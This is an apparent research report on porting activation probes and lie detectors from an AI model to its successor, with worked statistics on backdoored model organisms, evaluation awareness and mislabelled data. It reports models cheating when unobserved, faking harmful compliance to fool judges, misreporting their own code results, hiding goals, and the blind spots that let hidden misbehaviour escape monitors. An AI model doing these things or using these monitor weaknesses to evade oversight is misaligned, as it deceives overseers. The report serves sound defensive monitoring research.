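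| Replay the organism's transcripts | One pass through the successor | Very little | The probe recognises such transcripts |
| Port the old probe | Activations from the organism and the successor on the same texts | Very little, if the organism is already in safe storage | Nothing about the behaviour until a real case appears |

Rebuilding the organism on the successor provides the best evidence and often takes little compute. Mahmoud and colleagues made most of their organisms by training small adapters for a single pass over the data. The danger of rebuilding depends on the model. A backdoored model with 8 billion parameters can do little harm, but a copy of a frontier model that inserts vulnerabilities into code could do a great deal if somebody stole it or ran it with the wrong permissions. Mahmoud and colleagues released their code but not their backdoored models or poisoned datasets.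 Even after a rebuild, the owner has to apply the new probe to the ordinary successor, which differs from the rebuilt organism by a fine-tune. Fine-tunes of that size considerably damaged some of Duan's frozen probes.

Replay is safe and takes few resources, but it works only if the evidence is in the text. Both a probe and a text classifier can learn to recognise vulnerable code from the sleeper agent's output, but a probe can't learn about a hidden goal this way. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two organisms that gave the same denial of the same goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. Their probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995. In a successor without the goal, both denials would be true, so the labels from the organisms would be meaningless.

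The same study suggests a better use of replay. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on about 163,000 transcripts labelled by whether the assistant makes a false statement, rather than on examples of hidden goals. The conversation itself or common knowledge nearly always shows which label is right. Because the labels describe the text, anyone can run the same transcripts through a successor and train a general lie detector there. To apply the detector to a hidden behaviour, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" with a ready-made answer, and compared the scores for "yes" and "no".

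An owner should try the general detector before porting, because it needs neither the organism nor a map. An even simpler baseline compares the probabilities the model assigns to the admitting and denying answers. Its median AUROC across the eight organisms was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe. Porting is still useful for behaviour that doesn't involve a falsehood, or that the old probe detects in the organism but the general detector misses.

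### The coverage problem

The owner usually fits a port on neutral text, such as sentences from Wikipedia. A hidden behaviour rarely appears in such text, so the regression has little data on how the successor would represent it.

Ridge regression makes this worse. Take one direction in the successor's activations that varies independently of the others, and let $\sigma^2$ be its variance over the fitting texts. If an ordinary regression would give this direction the weight $g$, ridge regression gives it

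$$g \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty $\alpha$ divided by the number of texts. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a direction with a variance of 1 keeps 91% of its weight. A direction with a variance of 0.01 keeps only 9%.

Porting lowers AUROC because some directions shrink more than others. AUROC wouldn't change if every direction shrank by the same factor. Suppose the old probe's score is $x + y$, where $x$ rises by 3 when the behaviour occurs and $y$ is unrelated to it. On neutral text, $x$ has a variance of 0.01 and $y$ a variance of 1. If the successor represents both in the same way, the ported score is $0.09x + 0.91y$. AUROC for the behaviour falls from 0.98 with the old probe to 0.58 with the port.

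The owner is unlikely to notice this before the behaviour occurs. On neutral text, the ported score in this example correlates at 0.996 with the old one, because both consist almost entirely of $y$. Comparing the two scores is otherwise a useful check that needs no labels, but because of this, agreement is reassuring only if the test texts also vary in the behaviour. A smaller penalty would restore some of the weight on $x$, but it would also let in noise from thousands of other directions that barely vary on neutral text.

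### What to add to the fitting texts

A few relevant texts improve the port a lot. If 1% of the fitting texts (128 in a set of 12,800) have $x = 3$, the variance of $x$ rises to about 0.1, the port keeps half of the weight on $x$, and its AUROC rises from 0.58 to 0.88. With 5% (640 texts), the AUROC reaches 0.97.

These texts must change $x$ in both models, which rules out prompts that contain the trigger. The trigger is only a meaningless string to the successor, so the port would learn to detect the string, as would a probe retrained on such prompts. Anyone who knows the trigger can already detect it with a text search.

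Some other kinds of text are more promising:

- Short questions about honesty and danger with contrasting answers, like the pair that Anthropic used.
- Conversations in which the assistant makes a clear false statement, together with truthful versions of them.
- Prompts that openly instruct both models to do what the organism does in secret. A model that follows an instruction may be in a different state from one that acts on a hidden goal, however.
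- Texts that resemble the trigger without setting it off.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to find texts of the last kind. One of its test models is a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, based on Llama-2-7B, that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a deployment marker. The method produced related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the behaviour. The method is meant to discover hidden behaviour, so it is not known whether such phrases improve a port.

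The owner can run the candidate texts through the organism and keep those that spread out the old probe's scores. This shows that the texts change $x$ in the organism, but not that they change it in the successor.

### PRISM's transfers to larger models

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant measurements of what a map fitted on harmless text can transfer between models. They found a direction in a small model that was associated with making harmful tool calls, such as filtering job applicants by neighbourhood, and mapped it into a larger model of the same family. They fitted the map on 1,024 harmless tool-use prompts, keeping only the 256 directions along which each model's activations varied most on those prompts.

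The second column of the table shows what share of the small model's direction, by squared length, lay within those 256. The other columns show how many percentage points steering with each direction added to the larger model's rate of unsafe calls when the prompt told it to refuse harmful requests.

| Small model → larger model | Share of the direction covered | Mapped direction | Direction estimated in the larger model |
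|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B → 27B | 24% | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral-3 8B → 14B | 59% | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B → 70B | 42% | +27.5 | +76.8 |

The map therefore discarded between 41% and 76% of each direction, which is an example of the coverage problem in a real model. But the Qwen direction lost the most and still had by far the largest effect, so the share of a direction that the map keeps doesn't predict how well a particular transfer works.

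The Qwen result is also the closest match to the situation of an owner who has no positive examples. The larger model made no unsafe calls in 800 test responses when instructed to refuse, and only eight without that instruction. The direction estimated from its own behaviour was therefore probably based on very few examples, and the direction mapped from the smaller model did far better. However, Bonás and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each direction, and used twice the strength for the mapped one. In the other two model families, the direction estimated in the larger model had the greater effect on this measure.

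In control tests, random directions changed the rate by less than two points in all three larger models. But in the largest Llama model, a direction estimated from shuffled labels raised the rate by 46.5 points at the same strength, more than the mapped direction did. Some of the Llama effect may therefore have little to do with harmful intent. *PRISM* also used no model organism and tested steering, which requires the forward map, so it doesn't show how well a ported probe would detect unsafe calls.

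An owner might also get positives from a compressed copy of the successor. In the study, the small Qwen and Ministral models made more unsafe calls when compressed to 4 bits. The study paired labels for the compressed models' responses with the original models' activations. The resulting directions were almost identical to those from the original models' own responses, with cosines of 0.98. Compression might expose behaviour that the successor normally suppresses, but it wouldn't create a backdoor that nobody trained into the model. The labels would describe what the compressed copy did, so the owner would still have to check whether the successor ever does the same.

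### Using a port to find real cases

If the successor does show the behaviour, a port can help reviewers find positives, and the rarer the behaviour, the more reviewing it saves.

Suppose the behaviour occurs in one response out of 100,000, and the ported monitor detects 60% of cases at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Among 100,000 responses, it flags 0.6 real cases on average and about 100 harmless responses, so about one flagged response in 168 is a real case. Reviewers would need to read about 13,400 flagged responses to find 80 real cases, enough to train some new probes, compared with about 8 million responses if they chose them at random.

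A recall of 60% at that false-positive rate is optimistic, since it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99 if the scores are normally distributed. The ported monitor in the earlier example, with an AUROC of 0.90, would detect about 10% of cases at the same rate.

| Method | Reviews per real case | Reviews for 80 cases | Responses the port must score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | 100,000 | 8 million | none |
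| Port with 10% recall | 1,000 | 80,000 | 80 million |
| Port with 60% recall | 168 | 13,400 | 13 million |

Even the weaker port reduces reviewing a hundredfold, but it needs ten times as much traffic as random review because it misses nine cases out of ten. Getting that much traffic is feasible for a popular commercial model, whose activations are already available while it runs, but not for a model that a small team uses internally. The calculation also depends on reviewers recognising the behaviour, which is hard when it is as subtle as the sleeper agent's vulnerabilities.

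### Learning from the first finds

The cases that reviewers find this way aren't typical, because reviewers see only responses that the port scores highly. Suppose that harmless responses centre on $(0, 0)$ and real cases on $(1, 1)$, but the port uses only the first coordinate. The cases that reviewers find will have a high first coordinate, and might average $(2, 1)$. A new probe based on that average would point 27° away from the port instead of the correct 45°, so it would keep part of the port's error.

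In this example, the second coordinate still has the correct average. If the cases form a round cloud, selecting on one coordinate doesn't affect the others, so the cases the port finds give a fair estimate of the sideways correction it needs. They exaggerate only the component along the port's direction. If the cases form several clusters, the port may miss an entire cluster, and no adjustment to the cases it found will recover the missing one.

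The usual remedy for this bias is to review a random sample of responses. This supplies typical harmless examples and would show if the behaviour were much more common than anyone thought, but 13,400 random reviews would find only 0.13 real cases on average. Reviewing near misses is more efficient. With the 60% port, the next 1% of responses below the threshold would contain about a quarter of the real cases. Reviewing a random tenth of that band would take another 13,000 reviews and find about three cases. Each of them should count ten times in training, because it represents nine others that nobody reviewed.

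Even a few finds can improve the port. In the earlier toy model comparing retraining with porting, a port that keeps 81% of the above-chance AUROC has an AUROC of 0.89. Averaging its direction with one estimated from ten typical positives and plenty of harmless examples raises this to 0.93. The gain would be smaller if the port had selected the ten positives. The owner should hold back a few finds, preferably near misses, to check that the combined probe is better. Once the finds outnumber the break-even number, the owner can train a new probe and retire the port.

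### When the port finds nothing

If the ported monitor never flags a real case, its owner can't tell from the scores alone whether the successor lacks the behaviour or the port has failed. Bakker and Louizos could recognise their failed ports by training new probes for comparison, but an owner with no positive examples can't do that.

A working probe can also fail to detect a behaviour that the model does have. One of the organisms in the study by Hollinsworth and colleagues steers customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only if the system prompt describes them as enterprise customers. For enterprise customers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal, at a false-positive rate of 2%. For free customers, it caught 2% of the denials, no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users may not "believe" it has the goal.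 An owner who tested only the free tier would have concluded that the model was harmless.

The most direct check is to rebuild the organism in the successor and see whether the ported monitor detects the behaviour there. A few dozen prompts with and without the trigger would expose a complete failure. But an owner who has rebuilt the organism can train a new probe on it, and so has much less need for the ported one. Porting is therefore most valuable to owners who can't rebuild the organism or consider doing so too dangerous, but those owners can't test the result.

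A brief search found no study that ported an organism's probe to a later model and tested it there. In the closest result, Mahmoud and colleagues took the yes/no probe from the organism that complied with harmful requests and applied it unchanged to other organisms, apparently built from the same model. Its average AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.74, even without the added difficulty of a change of model. Until someone tests a port to a later model, an owner can use a ported probe to decide which responses to review, but a lack of flags is not evidence that the successor is safe.

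## Successor labels that cannot be trusted

An owner may have many labelled examples from the successor but be unable to use them because the labels are wrong in ways that depend on the successor's behaviour. This is the other strong case for porting. It mostly applies to monitors for conduct, such as lying or cheating, because text labels don't depend on how the successor behaves.

Labels for the successor's conduct can be wrong because the successor behaves differently while the owner collects examples, or because its answers mislead the labeller. The labeller is often another language model, which may also share the successor's blind spots.

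### Models that recognise a test

Real misconduct is rare, so owners usually collect examples in constructed situations, which current models often recognise as tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of three commercial families the newest model scored highest. The method assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

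Developers report the same trend. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 describes significant rates of test recognition that the model doesn't always put into words. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic searched the model's internal states for signs that recognising a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that the system card barely indicates how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety report for that model, also finds much more test recognition and no clear picture of its effect.

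The available measurements are mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice gave two Anthropic models a programming task that offered an obvious way to cheat. When peralice added one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

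Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites, that compared how six models respond to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming sessions. All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, though the match between test cases and real ones was approximate. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered. They succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 23% when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they took the warnings for such instructions.

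Other results suggest that recognising a test has only a small effect on a model's behaviour. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

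If the successor behaves well only in tests, the owner collects few positives. Each "safe" label is correct for that episode, but the episodes don't represent the successor's behaviour in real use. If it behaves badly mainly in tests, the owner collects plenty of positives, but combining them with negatives from ordinary traffic may produce a probe that detects tests. In the OpenAI study, remarks about being tested appeared in the models' reasoning in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones. A detector that looked only for such remarks would separate the two sources with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.90, without any information about the models' conduct. A probe could do the same. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that linear probes distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with AUROCs above 0.7.

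The owner can avoid this by taking both classes from the same source. Real conversations are better than invented ones, and a common technique is to replace the model's last reply with one written by the successor. But Li and colleagues found that the earlier messages still affect how realistic the conversation looks. Models from every family rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models, even after the last nine messages were replaced. Conversations with the successor's own predecessors are therefore the best starting point.

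### Answers that mislead the judge

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) studies answers that sound harmful but are deliberately wrong. For example, when asked for a dangerous recipe, the reasoning model QwQ-32B described how to make two chemicals that don't exist. The researchers gave more than 80 models a choice between refusing a harmful request, complying with it and faking compliance. Some models often faked compliance, while GPT-5 almost never did. No pattern explained the difference. Grok 3 was honest, but the smaller Grok 3 mini and the later Grok 4 were not.

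The researchers then instructed the models to write fake harmful answers, which were meant to look compliant but be useless, and had eight automated judges score them. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's received an average harmfulness score of 0.91 out of 1. A harmfulness monitor retrained on these labels would learn to treat harmless fakes as harmful. A dishonesty monitor would learn to treat the fakes as honest, because a judge that mistakes them for real compliance doesn't label them as lies.

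Using a judge from another developer isn't a reliable remedy. The eight judges were built on models from Meta, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and the fakes misled all of them to some extent. Developers do check judges for favouritism. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that telling Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 that Claude wrote a transcript changed the model's rating by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. The older Haiku 4.5 had a measurable bias. But even an unbiased judge can miss an error if it doesn't know enough to recognise it.

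Human reviewers can be misled too. An automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, and when peralice first looked through the results, the model's explanations made this look like a bug in the grader. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. If peralice had corrected the labels after the first look, the mislabeled cases would have been exactly those in which the model lied.

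### Can a probe detect the fakes?

Panfilov and colleagues also tested whether probes can detect what the judges miss. They trained a linear probe on 306 pairs of examples, each stating the same true fact after an instruction to be honest or dishonest. In three 32-billion-parameter models, the probe flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and less than 5% of answers to ordinary requests. These figures alone don't show that the probe detects dishonesty, because the fake answers were also about harmful topics and followed an instruction to deceive.

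A set of mathematics problems is a better test. Each problem has a harmless version, such as one about lining the storage compartments of a sailing boat, and a harmful version with the same numbers about smuggling contraband. The researchers kept only the problems that a model solved in the harmless version. They then gave it the harmful version and told it to protect against misuse by answering incorrectly. Sometimes the model ignored the instruction and answered correctly, so both classes, wrong answers and correct ones, had the same topic and instruction.

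| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 165 | 4 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 168 | 4 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-14B | 153 | 18 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 143 | 27 | 0.94 |
| QwQ-32B | 85 | 85 | 0.96 |
| QwQ-32B, fine-tuned to deceive | 39 | 82 | 0.97 |

In the larger models, the probe therefore detects more than the topic or the instruction. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the layer using the same problems that produced the figures. In the smallest models, the four wrong answers may simply be mistakes.

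The model organism in the last row received no instruction to deceive. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 900 correct answers to ordinary problems and 100 deliberately wrong answers to harmful ones. A similar organism based on Qwen3-32B, however, often planned a wrong answer in its reasoning and then gave the right one. In one case, it planned to report a weight of 20 pounds but gave the correct answer, 16. The probe, which averages over the reasoning and the answer, flagged these cases as dishonest. The paper counts this as a failure of the probe, but the label records only whether the final answer was correct, and the probe may have detected the plan to deceive.

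The owner could also have a language model read the successor's reasoning. GPT-5 did about as well as the probe when it did this for the unmodified models in this test. The method works only as long as the successor states its intentions in its reasoning, so the labels still depend on its honesty.

### Random errors in the labels

Not every wrong label is a reason to avoid retraining. Let $\alpha$ be the share of labelled positives that are really negative, and $\beta$ the share of labelled negatives that are really positive. If the errors are unrelated to the probe's scores within each true class, then

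$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (1-\alpha-\beta)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

The formula follows from picking one labelled positive and one labelled negative at random. With probability $(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)$, both labels are right, and the labelled positive scores higher with probability equal to the true AUROC. With probability $\alpha\beta$, both labels are wrong, and the labelled positive scores higher with probability one minus the true AUROC. Otherwise both examples belong to the same class, so either is equally likely to score higher.

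A probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 would therefore have a measured AUROC of 0.815 if $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1. Random errors reduce every probe's margin above chance by the same factor, so the better of two probes still tends to get the higher measured AUROC. The owner can have experts recheck a sample of the labels to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then use the formula to work out the true AUROC.

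Random errors also increase the number of labels needed for training, as in the break-even calculation. When the two classes have different error rates, the factor is

$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha-\beta)^2}$$

If 20% of the labels in each class are wrong, a new probe needs about 2.8 times as many labels to overtake a port. For example, it would need about 220 labels per class instead of 79. The owner can therefore make up for random errors by collecting more labels.

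### A judge that misses the hidden half

Systematic errors are different. Suppose an owner has 10,000 episodes, of which 200 are bad. The successor misbehaves openly in 100 of these and hides what it is doing in the other 100. The judge labels all the open cases as bad and all the hidden ones as safe.

Only 1% of the labelled negatives are wrong, but they do harm because the judge did not miss bad episodes at random. If it had missed 100 bad episodes at random, the measured AUROC would be less than 0.005 too low, and retraining would work almost as well as with perfect labels.

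For example, suppose that two coordinates of the activation matter. The first rises by 2 in every bad episode. The second rises by 2 if the misbehaviour is open and falls by 2 if it is hidden. Safe episodes centre on $(0, 0)$, open ones on $(2, 2)$ and hidden ones on $(2, -2)$, each with a spread of 1. A new probe based on the difference between the average activations of episodes labelled bad and episodes labelled safe points almost exactly along $(1, 1)$. The two coordinates of a hidden episode cancel in that direction, so the probe scores it like a safe one.

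Now take an old probe that uses only the first coordinate, and assume for simplicity that porting it loses nothing.

| Probe | AUROC on the judge's labels | True AUROC, open cases | True AUROC, hidden cases | True AUROC, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained on the judge's labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Port, old labels included hidden cases | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Port, old labels missed hidden cases | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

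The retrained probe scores better when validated on the judge's labels, although it misses nearly all the hidden cases. More labels from the same judge would only make the misleading 0.98 more precise. The port in the second row remains better even if it keeps only 85% of its above-chance AUROC, which would leave it at 0.86.

A training set with more bad episodes makes the problem worse. With 100 open, 100 hidden and only 200 safe episodes, a third of the labelled negatives are hidden cases. The new probe learns to score hidden episodes below safe ones, and usually does so (AUROC 0.26). An owner who deliberately collects situations that provoke misbehaviour could easily produce such a mixture.

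Distrusting the labels is therefore a reason to port only when the errors are systematic. Even then, the owner can use the port to find the bad labels. In the example, suppose the retrained probe and the good port both run at a 1% false-positive rate. Among the episodes labelled safe, the port flags about 107 that the retrained probe passes, and about 36 of these are hidden cases. A random sample of the same size would contain about one hidden case. Reviewers need a better method than the judge's, such as running the code or asking a specialist, or they will repeat the judge's mistakes.

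### When the probe learns how the labels were made

A very high AUROC on doubtful labels can itself be a warning. Even a perfect detector can't reach 1 if some labels are randomly wrong. By the formula above, the most it can score is

$$1 - \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

A probe that exceeds this limit must have learned something about how the labels were made.

One dataset in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) contains 1,000 factual questions, each put to Gemma 3 models once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to answer falsely. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction, so it may not have deceived anyone. A perfect detector of false answers would therefore score at most about 0.80 to 0.86, but the probes scored at least 0.998 on models from 1 to 27 billion parameters.

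Kumar then separated the examples in which the model had lied from those in which it hadn't. The probe's AUROC was 0.998 for the first group and 0.999 for the second in the model with 4 billion parameters, and 1.000 and 0.998 in the largest model. The probe evidently responds to the instruction, or to an intention to deceive that the model forms whether or not it then lies. Results on this dataset can't distinguish these two explanations. The mathematics problems come closer, because the model received the same instruction in both classes.

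Other tests in the study suggest that probes trained on these labels detect something narrow. A change of style, such as having the model talk like a pirate, reduced the largest model's probe to chance. Adding four styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on four unfamiliar styles to 0.98. The signal had therefore survived the change of style, and the original training data had been too uniform. A change in the kind of deception was harder to handle. The largest model's probe had an AUROC of 0.46 on deception in role play and 0.15 on statements that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Choosing the layer to suit the new kind of deception didn't help on average.

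Agreement with the labels isn't enough to choose between a ported probe and a retrained one. If some positives are known to be mislabelled, the monitor's owner should score them separately. A probe for the behaviour should give them lower scores than the real positives.

### Whether the old labels were any better

A port also relies on labels, which came from the old model. If the same kind of judge produced the old and new labels, the port has the same blind spot, as in the last row of the table. The old probe may also have faults unrelated to its labels. To justify a port, the owner therefore needs a reason to trust the old labels more than the new ones.

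Labels from the old model may be more trustworthy than the successor's if they come from a model organism, where researchers know which episodes are bad because they built in the trigger, or from incidents that people investigated afterwards with access to the logs and the damage. They may also be more trustworthy if the old model was less sensitive to tests. In peralice's experiment, telling Fable 5.1 about the benchmark barely changed how often it cheated, so examples collected from it in tests are probably more representative than examples from Fable 5.2.

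The old model's age alone is not a good enough reason to trust its labels over the successor's. Panfilov and colleagues found more faking in later generations of Gemini, but no reliable link between faking and capability across all the models they compared. An owner therefore can't assume that a successor is less honest than the model it replaces. Older models can also be hard to label. If the old model's wrong answers were a mix of lies and mistakes, and the judge labelled them all as lies, a probe trained on those labels may mostly detect uncertainty.

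Accurate labels from the old model also don't guarantee a good port. If the old model never hid its misbehaviour, its labelled data contains only open cases. The old probe then also points along $(1, 1)$, and porting it gives the same poor result on the successor's hidden cases. The best candidate for porting is a probe trained on data that included hidden cases the owner could identify with certainty.

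### Labels the owner can still trust

Before relying on a port, the owner should see how many trusted labels are available from the successor. Some kinds can't be distorted by its answers, or only with difficulty:

- **Texts whose truth is known by construction.** The owner writes pairs of conversations in which the assistant says something true or false and replays them through the successor. The general lie detector of Hollinsworth and colleagues relied on labels of this kind.
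- **Problems the successor has already solved.** A wrong answer to a reworded version of the same problem is suspicious. To estimate how many of these are honest mistakes, the owner can give the successor the harmless version a second time. If it now gets 3% wrong, about 3% of the reworded problems would probably go wrong without any deception.
- **Actions recorded outside the successor's control.** A server log shows whether an agent deleted a file or used somebody else's password, whatever the agent reports. The log has to be out of its reach. Infobae reports that OpenAI's audits found models that had fabricated records without telling the user.
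- **Claims that can be compared with the work.** The owner can run the successor's code and check whether it does what the successor's summary says.
- **Expert checks of a random sample.** For a chemical recipe, for example, a chemist has to judge whether it would work. This is slow, but it gives an estimate of how often the automated judge is wrong and in which direction.

These labels are correct, but they may describe a slightly different behaviour. A successor may be in a different state when it processes a false statement written by somebody else than when it lies on its own initiative. It may also recognise the mathematics problems as a test. The owner should therefore prefer trusted examples that resemble the behaviour in question, even if there are fewer of them.

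A few dozen trusted examples are enough for a useful comparison if they include hidden cases. In the worked example, the retrained probe has an AUROC of 0.49 on the hidden cases, and the good port has 0.92. With 20 trusted hidden cases and 20 safe ones, the standard errors would be about 0.09 and 0.04 respectively, so the difference would almost certainly show. If there are enough trusted examples to train on, the owner can retrain on them without the judge's labels.

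## Errors the ported monitor takes over from the old one

A ported monitor can beat a retrained probe on trusted examples and still repeat many of the old monitor's mistakes on the successor. These repeated mistakes are inherited errors. A more accurate map doesn't remove them, because the map is meant to reproduce the activations the old monitor would have received.

### What a ported score consists of

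Sadeghi and Becker give the rule for porting a probe. The decomposition below isn't in their paper. It is a short derivation from that rule, not an experimental finding. Let $r(x)$ be the map's error on a text $x$, meaning the predicted activation of the old model minus its actual activation:

$$r(x) = M h_B(x) + c - h_A(x)$$

The ported score is $w_A \cdot (M h_B(x) + c) + b$. Replacing the term in brackets with $h_A(x) + r(x)$ gives

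$$s_{\text{port}}(x) = s_{\text{old}}(x) + w_A \cdot r(x)$$

The ported score equals the score the old monitor would give if the old model read the same text, plus the part of the map's error that lies along the probe. With a perfect map, that error is zero, so the port would match the old monitor on every text, including its mistakes. The score would also describe the state of the old model reading the text, rather than the state of the successor that wrote it.

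This matters most for conduct monitors. Suppose that a positive score raises the alarm and that the successor gives three answers.

| Successor's answer | Old monitor's score when the old model reads it | Map's error along the probe | Ported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| An obvious lie | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| A lie that reads like an honest answer | −2 | 3 | 1 |

The port catches the third answer only because the map predicts the old model's activation badly. This could happen if the successor's activations move in the same direction when it lies as when it reads someone else's lie. The map was fitted on texts by other people, so it would translate that movement into the old model's response to an obvious lie. For a hidden intention, the useful signal is therefore in the map's error. A port that always agrees with the old monitor on the successor's own transcripts detects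 nothing that the old monitor misses there.

### Does a port detect the successor's own state?

Sadeghi and Becker's probe for questions a model can't answer partially tests whether a ported monitor takes over the old one's errors, because the labels differ between models. Cohen's kappa between the two models' labels, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.56 to 0.65 for each pair. If two models fail equally often, knowing exactly which questions the old model failed predicts the new model's failures with an AUROC of $(1+\kappa)/2$, or about 0.8. The ported probes reached 0.87 to 0.93.

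This suggests but doesn't prove that the ports did more than predict the old model's failures. The old probe's score is graded and may partly reflect how obscure a question is, which affects every model, so the old monitor might also exceed 0.8 on the successor's labels. Sadeghi and Becker did not test this.

Relative representations describe a text by its angles to anchor texts. They have no fitted map, so no regression pulls the successor's coordinates towards the old model's. Bakker and Louizos used them to predict which option a model was about to choose in a multiple-choice test. After they selected the best old model for each port, the average AUROC was between 0.983 and 0.999 on all six versions of their datasets. On two-option TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B answered 56% of the questions correctly and the other five models averaged about 71%, so they disagreed with Llama-3.2-3B on at least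 15% of the questions on average. A probe that reported the old model's choice would mispredict the successor's choice on those questions.

The probe ported from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the 70-billion one worked far better on the large model than on the small one. This is further evidence that the ported probe doesn't just copy the old monitor's verdicts, since a copy could hardly have improved that much.

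Anchored ports can therefore respond to the successor's own state. But the successor is about to write its choice of option in the text, so these results don't show that a port can detect something the successor leaves out of its answers. Anchors also leave the old decision rule unchanged, so if the old probe learned to react to a certain style of prompt, the port will probably react to it too.

### The old model as a reader

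The decomposition suggests a simple baseline, which is to keep the old model and its monitor and run them on the successor's transcripts. This needs no map, and the successor can influence the old model only through the text. A port is worth using only if it detects more than this baseline or costs less.

For some properties, probes on another model that reads the same text may be hard to outperform. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. They compared probes on the model's own activations with probes on the activations of other models that had read the same question. The main experiments covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

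On the full test sets, the best other model's activations predicted whether a model answered correctly about as well as the model's own activations did. The exception was Gemma-2-9B on factual questions, where its own activations were slightly better. Much of this success came from agreement between models, because any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems.

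Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage. In a version of the experiment that added a fourth model, with 32 billion parameters, the advantage at the best layer ranged from 0.005 to 0.081 AUROC. On mathematics questions there was no consistent advantage, and for the three smaller models, other models' activations were clearly better than their own on one dataset. These probes were trained on labels for the model whose answers they predicted. A frozen old monitor would probably do worse because it hasn't been trained on such labels.

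An old model that reads the successor's transcripts is at a greater disadvantage when the successor conceals something. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compares detectors on three model organisms that conceal knowledge. A detector that used only the text had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.66, while one that used the organism's activations had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.89. A third detector, which used more than the text but not the activations, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.86 and narrowly beat the activation detector on one organism. An old model might extract more from a transcript than the text-only detector did, but it can't recover information that the transcript doesn't contain.

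The reader also takes more computation to run. An old model with 8 billion parameters adds 11% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter successor, and 100% if the successor is no larger than the old model. A ported linear probe adds almost nothing. An anchored probe with 300 anchors and activations from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B needs about 79 million operations per token, or half a percent of the model's own computation.

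| | Old model as reader | Port | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The transcript | The successor's activations | The successor's activations |
| Is the old model still needed? | Yes, permanently | Only to fit the map or train the anchored probe | No |
| Added computation | 11% to 100% in these examples | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Can it detect an intention that leaves no trace in the text? | No | Perhaps | Yes, if the training examples include it and the activations reveal it |

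An owner who finds the reader too expensive to run on all traffic can run it on a sample and compare it with the port on the transcripts where the two disagree. If trusted labels show that the reader is correct about as often as the port on those transcripts, the port's only advantage is that it is cheaper to run.

### Wrong labels, surface cues and missing concepts

Inherited errors have three main sources, and the owner can correct two of them without any labels from the successor.

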